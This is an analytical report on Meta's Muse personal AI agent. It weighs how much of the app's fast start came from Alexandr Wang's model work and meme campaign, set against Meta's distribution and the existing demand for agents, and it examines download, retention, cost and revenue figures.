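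The three men's work overlapped more than this description suggests. Wang helped write Zuckerberg's memo, Friedman gave Wang the prompt that impressed him, and the tests for the model depended on what the product team thought an agent should do. Nobody outside Meta can say exactly whose suggestion led to a particular feature. But people with different interests, including Wang, describe the same broad division of work, so it is fairly well established.

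### Is he "the billionaire behind" Muse?

How much credit Wang deserves depends partly on how much the model matters. In *Meta's Amusing Muse* (2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler called Muse "pretty great" and specified that he meant "the personal agent product, not the actual models that power it". He thought the models seemed good too, but several companies had excellent models by then, and hardly anyone had made a good personal assistant. On that view, most of the credit should go to Friedman's side.

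Wang's best evidence for his part in Muse is the A/B tests. If the same app becomes much better or worse with a different version of the model, the two are hard to separate, and whoever improved the model improved the product. Wang has an interest in this argument because the model was his job, and Meta has not released the results. But the way errors add up over the many steps of a long task supports him, since good design can't make up for an agent that fails at one errand in three.

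The months on Anthropic's models show that Meta could build an early Muse without Wang's researchers. A finished version might also have run on a competitor's model, but Meta would have had to pay another company for every free user and send that company some of those users' private requests. Meta would also have had much less freedom to train the model on its own list of 100 behaviours. Wang's work probably turned a promising prototype into a product Meta could afford to give to millions of people.

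Wang is therefore one of the two or three most important people behind Muse. The Globes headline is misleading mainly because it names nobody else. Friedman discovered OpenClaw for Meta and shaped the product, and Zuckerberg set the goal, held Muse back and finally released it. The headline would fit Zuckerberg, who is also a billionaire, at least as well.

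## How large was Muse's early success?

Muse had one of the fastest starts of any phone app, and by December new users were more likely to keep using it than they had been in September. It was still tiny compared with Facebook or WhatsApp, and it is unclear whether it can cover its costs. Most of the public figures come from Sensor Tower, a market research company that estimates downloads because Apple and Google do not publish them.

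### First place in the App Store

Sunil (2026) reported on 11 September that Muse had reached second place in Apple's chart despite a slow start, in *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch*. A week later it took first place among free iPhone apps in the United States, according to Hall (2026) in *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*. Sing Tao's statement on 3 October that Muse had been number one for two weeks is consistent with that date. When the iPad version came out on 7 October, 9to5Mac wrote of "weeks" at the top, so Muse probably held first place until shortly before Globes published its profile, if not longer.

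Globes was right that Muse climbed quickly, since it took ten days. But Apple's chart mostly reflects recent downloads in one country, which gives a new app an advantage. Most people who wanted ChatGPT on their phones in September 2026 had installed it long before, and opening it again did not count as another download. Muse could therefore pass ChatGPT in the chart with a small fraction of its users.

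### How many people downloaded it?

Two reports citing Sensor Tower give download totals for September that appear to conflict. Witman quotes figures from a CNN report of 23 September, which said Muse had passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 gives a higher total over a shorter period, 2.8 million in the first 12 days. It also reports that Muse set a US record of 264,000 downloads in one day on 19 September.

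Neither source explains the difference, but the most likely reason is that the totals cover different places. The 2.8 million is for the United States and Canada together. US iPhone downloads alone could hardly have reached that number, because Muse had about 83,000 in roughly its first three days, and nine more days at its daily record would have brought the total to just under 2.5 million. CNN may also have used figures that were a few days old, and "topping" 2.5 million could mean a higher number.

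Downloads stayed high after that. *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing Yahoo Finance and Sensor Tower, reports that Muse had 5 million downloads by the end of September and that only 23 apps had ever had more reported downloads in their first 22 days. This ranking is a better measure of Muse's start than the chart position, because it compares Muse with other apps at the same age.

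The longest series of download figures is in 金融界's *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026), a Chinese report on research by Sensor Tower and Morgan Stanley. Muse averaged about 260,000 downloads a day in its first 30 days and about 510,000 a day in the 30 days to early December. Those two periods total about 23 million downloads, excluding the four weeks between them.

The first of those averages is a little hard to reconcile with the September totals. It amounts to 7.8 million downloads in 30 days. If 5 million of them came in the first 22 days, downloads must have averaged 350,000 a day over the next eight, well above the record set on 19 September. Either demand jumped in early October or the average includes phones or countries that the earlier totals left out.

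By December Muse was available in eight countries: the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Mexico, Australia, Britain and Brazil. About 70 percent of recent downloads came from outside the US. That leaves roughly 150,000 a day in the US, compared with a first-month average of 260,000 that came almost entirely from North America. Worldwide downloads nearly doubled, but US downloads fell, perhaps by about 40 percent. A fall after the first rush is normal, and it means growth now depends on new countries.

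In its headline, 金融界 puts Muse's reach at more than 700 million users. That figure is Morgan Stanley's estimate of how many people are online in those eight countries, and almost none of them have ever opened the app.

### Did Muse really beat ChatGPT?

华尔街见闻 compares Muse's 2.8 million downloads with 1.3 million for ChatGPT over the same span. The comparison flatters Muse because OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a website in November 2022 and did not release an iPhone app until 18 May 2023, at first only in the United States. An Android version followed in July. If Sensor Tower counted from 18 May, ChatGPT's total includes days when Canadians could not get the app.

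More importantly, ChatGPT was already famous when its app came out. UBS analysts estimated that about 100 million people used it in January 2023, four months before the app's release. People who already used ChatGPT in a browser had little need to install it on a phone that week. Muse came out on phones and the web on the same day, so the people most excited about it were downloading the app just when Sensor Tower was counting. Hutchinson notes that Muse was also ahead of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, but people could use Grok inside the social network X before it had its own app.

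Comparing the two products at a similar age is fairer. Muse had a little over 10 million accounts after six weeks, while ChatGPT, if UBS was right, had about ten times as many monthly users after two months. By that measure ChatGPT spread much faster, but it had the advantages of being available in many more countries and not prompting people to connect their email or a payment card. The title of David Senra's interview with Wang calls Muse the fastest-growing AI product *since* ChatGPT, which is easier to defend than the claim that Muse beat ChatGPT.

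### Did people keep using it?

Download figures leave out people who use Muse in a browser or in WhatsApp, and they include people who tried the app once and never returned. Account figures also include people who stopped using Muse. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people had set Muse up, but this is a running total that does not fall when people lose interest.

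Meta's internal figures, reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, are more informative. Around the end of September, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way. The extra users may include people who read what Muse sent them without prompting it, since the agent can start work by itself.

It was too early to tell whether Muse was keeping people's interest as well as attracting it, though Hutchinson took the 3 million weekly users as a sign that it was. At the late September rate, about 1.6 million people would have downloaded the app in the previous seven days, so up to half of the weekly users could have been trying it for the first time.

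A headline in 华尔街见闻 on 25 September put Muse at under a million daily active users. Since Muse had 3 million weekly users a few days later, this suggests that the average weekly user used it no more than two or three days a week. That is less disappointing for an agent than it might be for a social network. People do not book a holiday every day, and Muse can watch fares all day without the user opening the app.

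The best evidence that people stayed is retention, the share of new users still using an app a given number of days after installing it. 金融界 reports these figures from Sensor Tower and Morgan Stanley.

| Time after installing | Muse, 20 September | Muse, 4 December | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 73% | 73% | |
| 3 days | 40% | 51% | |
| 7 days | 30% | 45% | 43% |
| 14 days | 23% | 37% | 38% |

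In September, most people who tried Muse stopped using it within a few days. By December, nearly half were still using it after a week. The share who came back after the first day did not change, so the improvement came entirely from people who had already returned once. About four in ten of those people stayed for a week in September, and about six in ten did in December.

At least one of the dates is wrong. Muse launched on 8 September, so nobody could have used it for 14 days by the 20th. The 23 percent figure must be a later measurement or a projection. The seven-day figure for 20 September is possible, but it can cover only people who installed Muse in its first five or six days, when downloads were still low.

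The two columns also describe different people. Most of the recent downloads came from countries where Muse was not available in September, and Meta had released a stronger model in the meantime. Either a better product or a keener audience would raise retention. The comparison with Facebook is also imperfect, because many people who install Facebook already have an account and are putting the app on a new phone. Even so, few new apps retain users about as well as Facebook does, and this is stronger evidence for calling Muse "successful" than anything available when the profile appeared in October.

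### Outages and computing shortages

In the same headline of 25 September, 华尔街见闻 reported repeated problems with Muse before it had a million daily users: Meta had downgraded the service, agents were failing at their tasks, and a shortage of computing power was becoming visible.

Part of the reason was that people used Muse far more heavily than Meta had planned for. Just after the launch, Wang wrote on X that the first users were doing ten times as much with it as testers had, according to *Meta just launched its most important product since WhatsApp and Instagram* (UncoverAlpha, 2026), an investor's newsletter published the next day. If Meta had based its plans on the tests, it would have had enough computing power for only a tenth of the users it expected.

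Agents are also expensive to run, since one errand can take dozens of calls to the model and every user's virtual machine needs memory and storage. UncoverAlpha estimated the cost by assuming that Muse reaches 100 million monthly users and that each uses 5 to 10 million tokens a week, a small part of the free allowance. That comes to between 26 and 52 quadrillion tokens a year. At 10 to 20 cents per million tokens, running the model would cost Meta between $2.6 billion and $10 billion a year, not counting the virtual machines.

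These are guesses by someone outside Meta, and the price per token in particular could be well off. Under the same assumptions, the bill for September's 3 million weekly users would have been only $1.5 million to $6 million a week. Meta could easily afford that, so the trouble in September was probably a shortage of available machines, because a company can't install more chips in the week an app becomes popular.

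According to UncoverAlpha, Zuckerberg told investors in the summer that outsiders were offering a premium to rent Meta's computing power. Every free errand Muse runs therefore uses capacity that Meta could have sold. On the October earnings call, he said he planned to make Muse's use of computing power ten times as efficient within a year, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026).

### Meta's share price

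Sing Tao credited Muse with lifting Meta's shares by almost 20 percent. 华尔街见闻 reported in late September that the company had gained about $234 billion in market value over five trading days. The two figures may describe the same rise, but neither source gives enough detail to confirm this.

Some observers credited Wang personally. Adam Khoo, a technology investor, wrote on X that people had thought Zuckerberg was mad to spend $5 billion to hire Wang, and that the product developed under Wang had now added around $200 billion to Meta's value.

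Muse was very likely a large part of the reason Meta's shares rose. They jumped as the app took first place, and Globes also attributed the jump to its success. But a share price reflects what investors expect from the whole company, and Meta had other news in the same weeks. It had just released Muse Spark 1.3. At its Connect event on 23 September it showed Muse Charm, new VR glasses at $1,299 and a third generation of its Ray-Ban smart glasses from $249. Its advertising business was also having an excellent quarter, which investors may have begun to suspect.

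To isolate Muse's effect, an analyst would have to estimate how much Meta's shares would have moved anyway, given how the market and similar companies performed that week, and subtract that from the actual rise. The analyst would then have to divide the remainder between Muse and the other news. None of the figures in circulation comes from such a calculation; each is the whole rise, attributed to Muse.

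It is also unclear how much of the gain lasted. By 21 October the shares were up only 5.7 percent for the year, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, an Associated Press report (Veiga, 2026). If they rose nearly 20 percent in September and kept all of that gain, they must have been down about 12 percent for the year beforehand. Otherwise, they had already lost some of it. In early November, Fortune reported the biggest fall in technology shares in years, the sort of event that lowers Meta's share price whatever people think of its app.

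### Capital spending and the third-quarter results

Investors care so much about Muse because Meta is spending so much. It expects capital expenditure of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mainly on data centres and their equipment. That is nearly double the 2025 total, and Witman writes that investors flinched each time Meta raised the forecast. Hutchinson notes that the company has also committed more than $600 billion to AI infrastructure in the United States over three years.

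Until September, Meta had no popular AI product to show for this spending. It justified the spending to investors by pointing to AI that improved its advertisements and to models that might lead to something later. A hit app made the spending look less risky, which may explain why the market reacted so strongly to a product that was free for nearly everyone.

Meta published its third-quarter results on 21 October. Revenue grew 26 percent to $64.6 billion, and profit was $9.86 billion after a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with 48 states over teenagers' mental health. Zuckerberg listed Muse among the quarter's "major milestones" and said, "Our investments are paying off." Veiga reports that the shares rose another 2.9 percent after the announcement.

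The results are weak evidence for that remark as it applies to Muse. The quarter ended on 30 September and included only 23 days of Muse, so subscriptions sold in that time could not have visibly changed revenue of $64.6 billion. Most of Meta's income comes from advertising in apps that 3.64 billion people use every day. Muse's 10 million accounts equaled less than 0.3 percent of that audience, though it had launched in only two countries.

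Lenders viewed the spending less favorably than shareholders did in September. On 2 November, Fortune reported that S&P, which rates companies' ability to repay debt, had given Meta a negative outlook, a warning that a lower rating may follow. Fortune linked the outlook to the risks of the AI spending boom.

### How Muse could make money

Meta already charges $20 and $100 a month for Muse's two larger tiers. A subscriber to the $20 tier pays $240 a year, more than three times the roughly $67 that Meta earns annually from each daily user of its apps. UncoverAlpha calculates that if 1 percent of those daily users subscribed at an average of $30 a month, Meta would gain about $13 billion a year in revenue.

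The arithmetic is right, but 1 percent means 36 million paying subscribers, more than three times the number of people who had set up Muse by late October. Wang has also said that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users, and people seldom pay for more of something when they already have enough. If 5 percent of October's 10 million accounts paid $30 a month, they would bring in $180 million a year, equal to about half a day of Meta's capital spending at the midpoint of its 2026 forecast.

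Commissions might eventually bring in more. Zuckerberg told Alex Heath of Sources that Muse should cover its own cost through the money it makes or saves for its users. Meta would keep a tiny share of each deal, which the business on the other side might pay. According to UncoverAlpha, commissions have more potential than subscriptions because they could extend beyond online shopping. Facebook Marketplace, where people sell things to one another, is an obvious place to begin. It has more than 1.1 billion monthly users, and Meta earns very little from it.

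The revenue from a commission would depend on its size, which Zuckerberg has not given. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that AI agents would handle $190 billion to $385 billion of American online spending by 2030, according to *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026). If a quarter of that passed through Muse, which would be a remarkable share, a 1 percent cut would earn Meta roughly $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year, and a 5 percent cut $2.4 billion to $4.8 billion. The 1 percent cut would not cover the low end of UncoverAlpha's estimate of the cost of running the model, but the 5 percent cut might.

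If the promised tenfold gain in efficiency cut costs in proportion, the annual cost of serving 100 million users would fall to between $260 million and $1 billion, and even a small commission could then leave a profit.

Advertising is the hardest of the three to predict. Muse carries no advertisements, but it could help Meta sell them elsewhere, because shop owners who link it to their advertising accounts may buy more if an agent does the work. Analysts at JPMorgan have written that tens of millions of businesses could eventually use Muse. Putting advertisements into Muse itself would be riskier, because a person who asks an agent to find the best hotel needs to believe that no hotel has paid for the answer.

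The experts who doubted Muse's business prospects in גלעד's September article have not been proved wrong. Zuckerberg's own timetable is similar. 东方财富网 reports that on the October call he hoped for large profits within several years.

### Amazon's block

Within a fortnight, Amazon had obstructed the plan to earn commissions. It asked Meta to remove its site from Muse entirely, then blocked the agent from shopping there, Bishop (2026) reported on 21 September in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and said Muse's access would violate its user agreements. It also planned to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

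These concerns have some basis, since researchers found flaws in Muse that autumn. But Amazon also has advertising revenue at stake, which comes to $68.6 billion a year, nearly a tenth of its total revenue. Companies pay Amazon to show their products near the top of its search results, where people see them while looking for something else. An agent can read the whole page, ignore the paid listings and buy whatever best fits its instructions. People familiar with the matter told Herrera that executives also feared losing their relationship with customers, who might come to think of Amazon as just the warehouse that fills Muse's orders.

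The block was a particular problem for Meta because shopping is Muse's most common use, according to Zuckerberg. Amazon is the largest online shop in the United States, so a shopping agent that cannot access it will often miss the product or price its user wanted.

In October Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that few customers were buying through outside agents, because the experience was "still not great" and no more convenient than going to a retailer directly. Jassy did not name Muse and had an interest in playing down the threat, but some evidence supports his view. A study Fortune covered in November found that AI agents sent to buy televisions and laptops got it wrong nearly half the time. The same month, Fortune reported that 72 percent of Americans did not plan to use AI shopping for holiday gifts. In a National Retail Federation survey, though, roughly half of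 holiday shoppers planned to use AI in some way to help with purchases. Both results can be right if many people want advice from AI but do not want it to do the buying, or if the surveys asked different groups. In *Amazon's fight with Meta* (2026), Bishop asked whether shoppers want agents at all, who would set the rules, and how money would change hands.

Herrera reported on November 25 that Meta and Amazon had met several times to discuss connecting Muse to Amazon's store, and that the main difficulties were advertising and how Muse would handle search results. Jassy had said publicly that month that Amazon might admit outside agents in return for a "fair exchange of value". That could mean showing Muse's users some of Amazon's advertisements, or it could mean a payment from Meta, which would then be paying a commission on Muse's most popular kind of errand instead of collecting one. Both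 companies declined to comment. Any deal would probably need approval from Jassy and Zuckerberg.

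## Why did Muse take off, and how much was Wang's doing?

Judging by Sing Tao's (星島日報) account of the Journal's reporting, the profile gives two reasons for Muse's success. Wang's team worked intensively on the product after the early Muse Spark disappointed, and Wang then promoted it in the language of the internet. The longer of the two Globes headlines mentions his love of memes before the app.

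Wang worked hard to promote Muse, but his best-known stunts came after the app had reached first place. Muse probably took off mainly because many people wanted a personal agent and Meta offered one that was free and easy to set up. Wang's researchers helped make it usable, so his work on the model may deserve more credit than his jokes.

### More than 300 posts

Business Insider counted more than 300 posts by Wang on X between the launch on 8 September and about 23 September. Most were memes and nearly all were about Muse, according to 凤凰网's *Meta首席AI官连发300条推文，为Muse造势并嘲讽对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Business Insider article. A post usually got at least tens of thousands of views.

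In the first days, Wang mostly passed on praise from other people in technology. He reposted Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, and told readers that their most fashionable friend was already using Muse. Collison was not a neutral reviewer, since Muse pays for things through Stripe's digital wallet. Wang also promoted ordinary users who said Muse had saved them money or dealt with a chore. Business Insider warned its readers not to rely on Wang's selection. Its writer Katie Notopoulos had found Muse useful but could not get it to finish some tasks.

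He also mocked competitors. He called Instinct, the start-up agent that was popular in Silicon Valley over the summer, "Insect", and joked that the logos of OpenAI and Anthropic resembled a part of the human body.

When someone praised his social media team, Wang replied that he wrote everything himself and wouldn't let anything corporate near what he called his tweet cannon. In October he admitted that ideas for Muse memes had distracted him during company meetings. "I have to get this out," he recalled thinking, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI chief Alexandr Wang says he was distracted by meme ideas* (2026).

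He did all this on X, and by the time of Business Insider's count he had posted nothing on Threads, Meta's competing network, since the launch. Many AI developers, investors and technology reporters spend their time on X, though it would be a strange choice for reaching the general public.

### The $1,000 challenge

A few days after the launch, Wang asked on X whether Muse could "make you $1000", and people answered under the hashtag #MuseMoneyChallenge. Dina (2026) collected some of the replies in *Meta’s AI chief wants Muse to make you $1,000*. Joseph Devoy, a start-up founder, said Muse had found him car insurance for $3,500 a year less than he was paying, and had bought the new policy and cancelled the old one in about five minutes. Nick Prince, a product manager at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said it had saved him $1,250 at a car dealership by warning him against extras and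 a large fee. Another user got a refund for a book subscription that his wife had forgotten to cancel a year earlier.

Business Insider found that many of the replies came from Meta employees, but did not say what share. Dina adds that none of the savings had independent before-and-after figures, and a cheaper insurance policy may also cover less. People who tried Muse and saved nothing had little reason to reply. The replies show that Muse could do useful things for some people, but not how often it did them.

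The challenge was still good marketing. It gave people a specific reason to try a kind of software most of them had never used, and a reason to pay for it.

### Jolly

Jolly, the sleepy creature from the first prototype, became the star of Wang's posts. 凤凰网 compares it to a smiling sloth. Landymore (2026), in *People Are Already Lusting After Meta's New AI Assistant Muse*, describes it as a cross between a Labubu (a furry collectible toy) and a bean-shaped character from the video game Fall Guys. He writes that Microsoft was the only other large AI developer with a similar character, Mico, and that it had promoted Mico much less.

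Wang put Jolly into scenes that people in the industry would recognise, such as the awkward moment when Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not hold hands. Around 23 September the memes became sexual. In one, apparently advertising a link between Muse and the file-storage service Box, Jolly winks over its shoulder with its bottom towards the viewer. Another, modelled on a scene in the film *Challengers*, shows it in bed with two men. Wang wrote "some of y'all way too thirsty for muse" above a third.

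Opinions of the campaign were mixed. Nick Braund, who founded the public relations agency Words+Pixels, told Business Insider that Wang was trying to make Muse part of meme culture by avoiding corporate jargon as much as possible, and that he was deliberately sounding unlike any other senior technology executive. The A.V. Club's *We're aware of Meta's push to sex-meme its AI mascot* called the strategy "sleazy" but said it might be working, because GitHub and Spotify had posted tamer Jolly memes. Both companies were announcing their own connections to Muse at the time, so they had a reason to join in.

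Landymore thought it was too early to judge the mascot, Jolly, although Wang had succeeded in getting other people to make crude pictures of it. The pictures show how far the joke spread, but people can enjoy them without giving Meta access to their email.

### The shirt and the open letter

At Meta's Connect event on 23 September, Wang wore camouflage Crocs and a 1990s-style camouflage T-shirt with a deer's head on it. People on X guessed that the shirt was an $800 Hermès. Wang called this slander and said he had paid $30 for it at a second-hand shop in Santa Cruz, plus about $60 for the Crocs and $5 for his Calvin Klein underwear. 华尔街见闻 reports that some observers think he cultivates the look to seem less like a corporate executive. He didn't adopt it just for Connect, since he had dressed much the same way for his Core Memory interview and for important internal meetings.

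Shortly afterwards Wang published a much more earnest open letter. He wrote that most people never say what they really want, because practical obstacles wear the dream away first. He considered each unfulfilled desire a silent tragedy of human potential. He argued that a few fanatics who somehow got what they wanted had shaped the world so far, and that Muse was meant to give the other eight billion people the same chance. He described it as a second brain that could understand half a sentence, make a plan, send the emails and look for the money.

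The letter is similar to Zuckerberg's 2025 memo on personal superintelligence, which Wang helped write. It also contains far bigger promises than the savings challenge did. In September, people mostly asked Muse to cancel subscriptions and compare prices.

### Did downloads follow the posts?

If Wang's campaign was the main cause of Muse's rise, downloads should have increased after his most successful posts. Public download figures are not detailed enough to check this day by day, but they show the order of events.

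| September 2026 | Downloads and chart position | Promotion, partners and press |
|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | about 83,000 US iPhone downloads; second place | launch coverage; Wang starts posting |
| 12–19 | most of the first 2.8 million downloads in the US and Canada; first place; record day on the 19th | the savings challenge; an Axios article on users' savings |
| 20–22 | first place | links with PayPal and Shopify; Amazon's block; reports that Muse had passed ChatGPT |
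| 23–30 | about 5 million downloads by the end of the month | Connect and the shirt; the sexual Jolly memes; the open letter |

The shirt, the letter and the memes that attracted most coverage all came after Muse reached first place, so they cannot have caused its rise, though they may have helped it stay there.

Wang's earlier posts are harder to rule out as a cause, but something other than their volume must have changed, because he kept posting at about the same rate while downloads rose. He posted 300 times in 15 days, and Business Insider described a later burst of more than 100 posts in five days, which both work out to about 20 a day. Over roughly the same period, daily downloads in the United States rose from under 30,000 (counting only iPhones) to a record 264,000.

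Wang had probably posted about 240 times by 19 September. As a rough estimate, if each post got 50,000 views and one view in 100 led directly to a download, the posts would account for 120,000 downloads, or about 4 percent of the 2.8 million. If the posts averaged 500,000 views, the share would be 43 percent. One download per 100 views is probably too high, because many of the views came from the same followers seeing post after post.

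The calculation leaves out people who heard about Muse from someone who had seen a post, as well as the effect of the App Store chart. Apple shows its most downloaded apps to people browsing for something new, and news outlets report on them, as *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download* (Revell, 2026) did on 22 September. A small early push can therefore bring an app many more users later. Muse was already second on the chart by 11 September, when it had relatively few downloads, and some of Wang's followers were probably among its first users.

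The savings challenge fits the timing better than anything else Wang did, because it began just before or during the week when downloads took off. But that was also the week when the first users had finished trying Muse and could tell their friends about it, so the timing alone cannot show whether the challenge or word of mouth mattered more.

### The free tier

Muse was free from the first day, with a usage allowance large enough for most people. Alex Heath of Sources pointed out that start-ups such as Instinct and Town were competing for the same customers without an existing business to pay for so much free use. This gave Meta an advantage that a start-up's founder could not have matched by posting.

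Price alone doesn't seem to explain Muse's growth, though, because Muse cost the same on 8 September as on 19 September, and Sunil described the launch as slow. The free tier probably helped mainly by removing an obstacle, since few people would pay to find out whether they wanted an agent. They also had to hear about Muse and think of something for it to do.

### Promotion in Meta's own apps

Meta could show Muse to billions of people without paying anyone. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Muse personal AI*, reported that Muse launched both as an app and as a chatbot inside Meta's existing services. Meta had used its reach this way before. Threads passed 100 million sign-ups within five days of its July 2023 launch, helped by a feature that let people join with their Instagram accounts.

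Muse's first three days looked nothing like that, even allowing for a launch limited to adults in North America. Either Meta did not promote it heavily at first, or people saw the promotion and ignored it. The jump after 11 September could have come from Meta starting to advertise Muse across Facebook and Instagram, but it could also have come from word of mouth.

Comparing accounts with downloads is a better test of WhatsApp's effect, because people can use Muse there without installing the app. If many had done so, Muse would have had many more accounts than downloads. By 21 October it had a little over 10 million accounts, and at Sensor Tower's average rate for the first month it would have had about 11 million downloads. WhatsApp therefore probably did not bring in many people who skipped the app, unless a large share of those who downloaded it never opened an account.

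Duprey (2026), in *The 1 Reason Why Meta's Muse Is No. 1 AI App*, argued that Muse's quality had nothing to do with its reaching first place. He wrote that Muse had passed ChatGPT without beating it on a single benchmark, and that investors were rethinking what gives a large technology company an edge in AI. The benchmark point is weaker than it sounds, because most published benchmarks measure how well models answer questions or write code, and those scores are of little use to someone who wants a refund from an airline. But his broader argument is consistent with the fact that people download an app before they know how well it works.

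### Paid advertising

Paid advertising is hard to separate from promotion in Meta's apps, because Meta would be buying much of the ad space from itself. The main cost would be the revenue from ads it could have sold instead. If paid advertising was the main reason Muse took off, downloads should have fallen when Meta cut its ad spending, and users who came through ads should have left sooner than those who came on a friend's advice.

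US downloads fell during the autumn, but that is normal for a new app, with or without advertising. The public estimates don't separate people who installed Muse after seeing an advertisement from those who had seen a meme or a news report.

### A better product?

Most of Muse's early downloads probably came from curiosity, which a savings story or a high place in the chart could create as well as a good product could. If Muse rose mainly because it was more reliable than earlier agents, its first users should have kept using it and recommended it to others. But most new users in September stopped using it within a week, and reviewers had mixed results. The slow start followed by a jump is still consistent with recommendations, which take a few days to spread.

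Reliability explains Muse's growth in the later months better than memes do. By December, new users were much more likely to stay, and memes don't make an agent better at tasks such as booking the right hotel. Muse also only had to be better than OpenClaw in a few respects, such as ease of set-up, to reach many more people.

### Links with well-known shops

Wang promoted new partnerships with PayPal, Shopify, Expedia and Instacart in the week of 21 September, two or three days after Muse's record day. The launch version already had connectors and a way to pay, so the partnerships could have expanded what Muse did without having caused its first success. Business Insider thought these connections could set off a boom like the one that followed the opening of Apple's App Store, and that may turn out to be right.

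Amazon's block in late September was an accidental test of the same explanation. If people had come to Muse mainly to use it in famous shops, losing the largest one in the United States should have reduced downloads. They still averaged about 260,000 a day over the first month, close to the record from before the block. But some people who downloaded Muse may not have known about the block until they tried to order something.

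### People already wanted an agent

OpenClaw had become popular early in the year without Meta's money, Meta's apps or Wang's posts, and Instinct followed in August. Both attracted users, though OpenClaw was held back by being hard to install and sometimes dangerous, and Instinct by being open only by invitation. We would expect several unrelated products to attract users in this way if demand for agents was the main cause of Muse's success.

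This explanation has the best support, because the demand existed before anyone promoted Muse. However, the early users of OpenClaw and Instinct were mostly programmers, investors and others who like trying new software, and their enthusiasm for OpenClaw had faded by the summer. They showed that an agent could excite people, but not that millions of Americans would connect one to their email.

Demand for agents also does not explain why people chose Muse in particular. The most plausible reasons are its free tier, its simple set-up, and Meta's size, which got the launch same-day coverage from every major news outlet. The growth since September supports this. Most of the recent downloads came from outside the United States, in countries such as Japan and Brazil where people could not use Muse until Meta expanded access, and a joke in English about Altman and Amodei probably persuaded few of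 them.

### Why a profile credits one person

A profile needs a central character, and Wang is a very good one. He has a mullet and several billion dollars, and he regularly posts pictures of a furry creature's bottom. It is much harder to write 1,200 words about a free token allowance, so a profile is likely to focus on Wang even if the allowance brought in more users.

Wang's posts were also public, so Business Insider could count them. Outsiders can't see the work done inside Meta to improve Muse's memory, choose when to promote it on Instagram or find enough computers to run it, so they will naturally give that work less weight when explaining Muse's success.

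The profile's timing also matters, because newspapers write about the person behind a product once it is a hit. In June, before Muse took off, the Financial Times was reporting complaints about Wang's management. If Muse had failed in September, the same story about Wang thinking up memes in meetings could have appeared in an article about a distracted executive at a company that had just cut thousands of jobs.

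The explanations also credit different people. Zuckerberg decided to pay for the free tier and controls the apps where Meta could promote Muse. Wang shares credit for the product with Nat Friedman's team. The posts were the only factor that was Wang's alone, and they were probably not the most important one.

### What evidence could settle it

Meta has much better evidence than outsiders. Apple tells developers how many downloads came from searches, browsing the store, other apps and websites. A large number from Facebook and Instagram in the week after 11 September would suggest that Meta's own promotion drove many of the downloads. But if someone saw Jolly on X and then searched for Muse, Apple would attribute the download to search, so these figures would miss some of Wang's influence. Meta could measure part of that influence by asking new users where they first heard of Muse.

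An experiment would be more convincing. Meta could show an ad for Muse to a million randomly chosen Instagram users and hide it from another million. If 6,000 people in the first group and 4,000 in the second installed the app, the ad would have caused about 2,000 installations, or a third of the first group's total. Meta already sells such tests to its advertisers. It could also follow both groups for a month to see whether the additional users stayed.

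Nobody can hide Wang's posts from half the public in the same way, but Meta's gradual expansion abroad allows a partial test. People in Britain could see his memes from September but could not use Muse until 24 November. If the posts created much demand, Britons who follow technology news on X should have rushed to install it in the first few days, before Meta's local promotion had time to work. A slow start like the American one would suggest that the memes had entertained them without making them want the app.

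## Has Wang brought Meta back into the AI race?

By the autumn of 2026, people seriously compared Meta's models with the best ones, but Meta had not caught up with Anthropic or OpenAI. The Globes claim is therefore right only if "back in the race" means that Meta is a credible competitor again.

The claim could also be about Muse, which might have become popular even if it had kept running on Anthropic's models, as the prototype did. But Meta can also use a good model in its coding agent and its glasses, and Zuckerberg said on Cheeky Pint that he expects superintelligence to help run the company better too.

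### How to read the scores

The most useful evidence about the models comes from Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on many developers' models and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. Developers also publish comparisons, but they choose which tests to show.

Meta's progress is hard to follow on the index because the tests keep changing. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version on 4 September, dropping a science test that had become too easy and adding simulated office projects that last several weeks. It changed the index again three days later. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5, in which five of the nine tests were new or upgraded.

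Meta's models scored 62 in early September, 56 in mid-October and 44 in November. The scores are for three different models on three versions of the index, so the drop doesn't show that Meta's models got worse. Each score is meaningful only when compared with other companies' scores on the same version.

### Muse Spark, April to September

Muse Spark scored 52 in April, placing fourth behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (both 57) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (53). A Meta executive said the model was not a new state of the art but was competitive with the leading labs' latest models, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026).

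*Life After Llama* reported a wider gap in coding, where Muse Spark scored 47 and GPT-5.4 scored 57. Weaker coding is a problem for a personal agent as well as for a programmer's tool, because agents often write code to do ordinary jobs. When Muse coaches Zuckerberg in martial arts, for example, it writes a program to pull frames out of the video, though he never sees the code.

Muse Spark did better at reading charts and answering health questions. More than 1,000 doctors helped Meta prepare its health training data. In Meta's own tests, the model came first on a hard set of medical questions, scoring 42.8 percent to GPT-5.4's 40.1 percent.

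Muse Spark used about 59 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 116 million for GPT-5.4 and 158 million for Claude Opus 4.6. During training, Meta had penalised the model for reasoning at unnecessary length. It first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to reach the same answers in fewer words, and then used the extra room to solve harder problems. Meta also said Muse Spark matched Llama 4 Maverick, one of its 2025 models, with less than a tenth of the computing power for training. If that is right, the new team had found better methods and was not just spending more.

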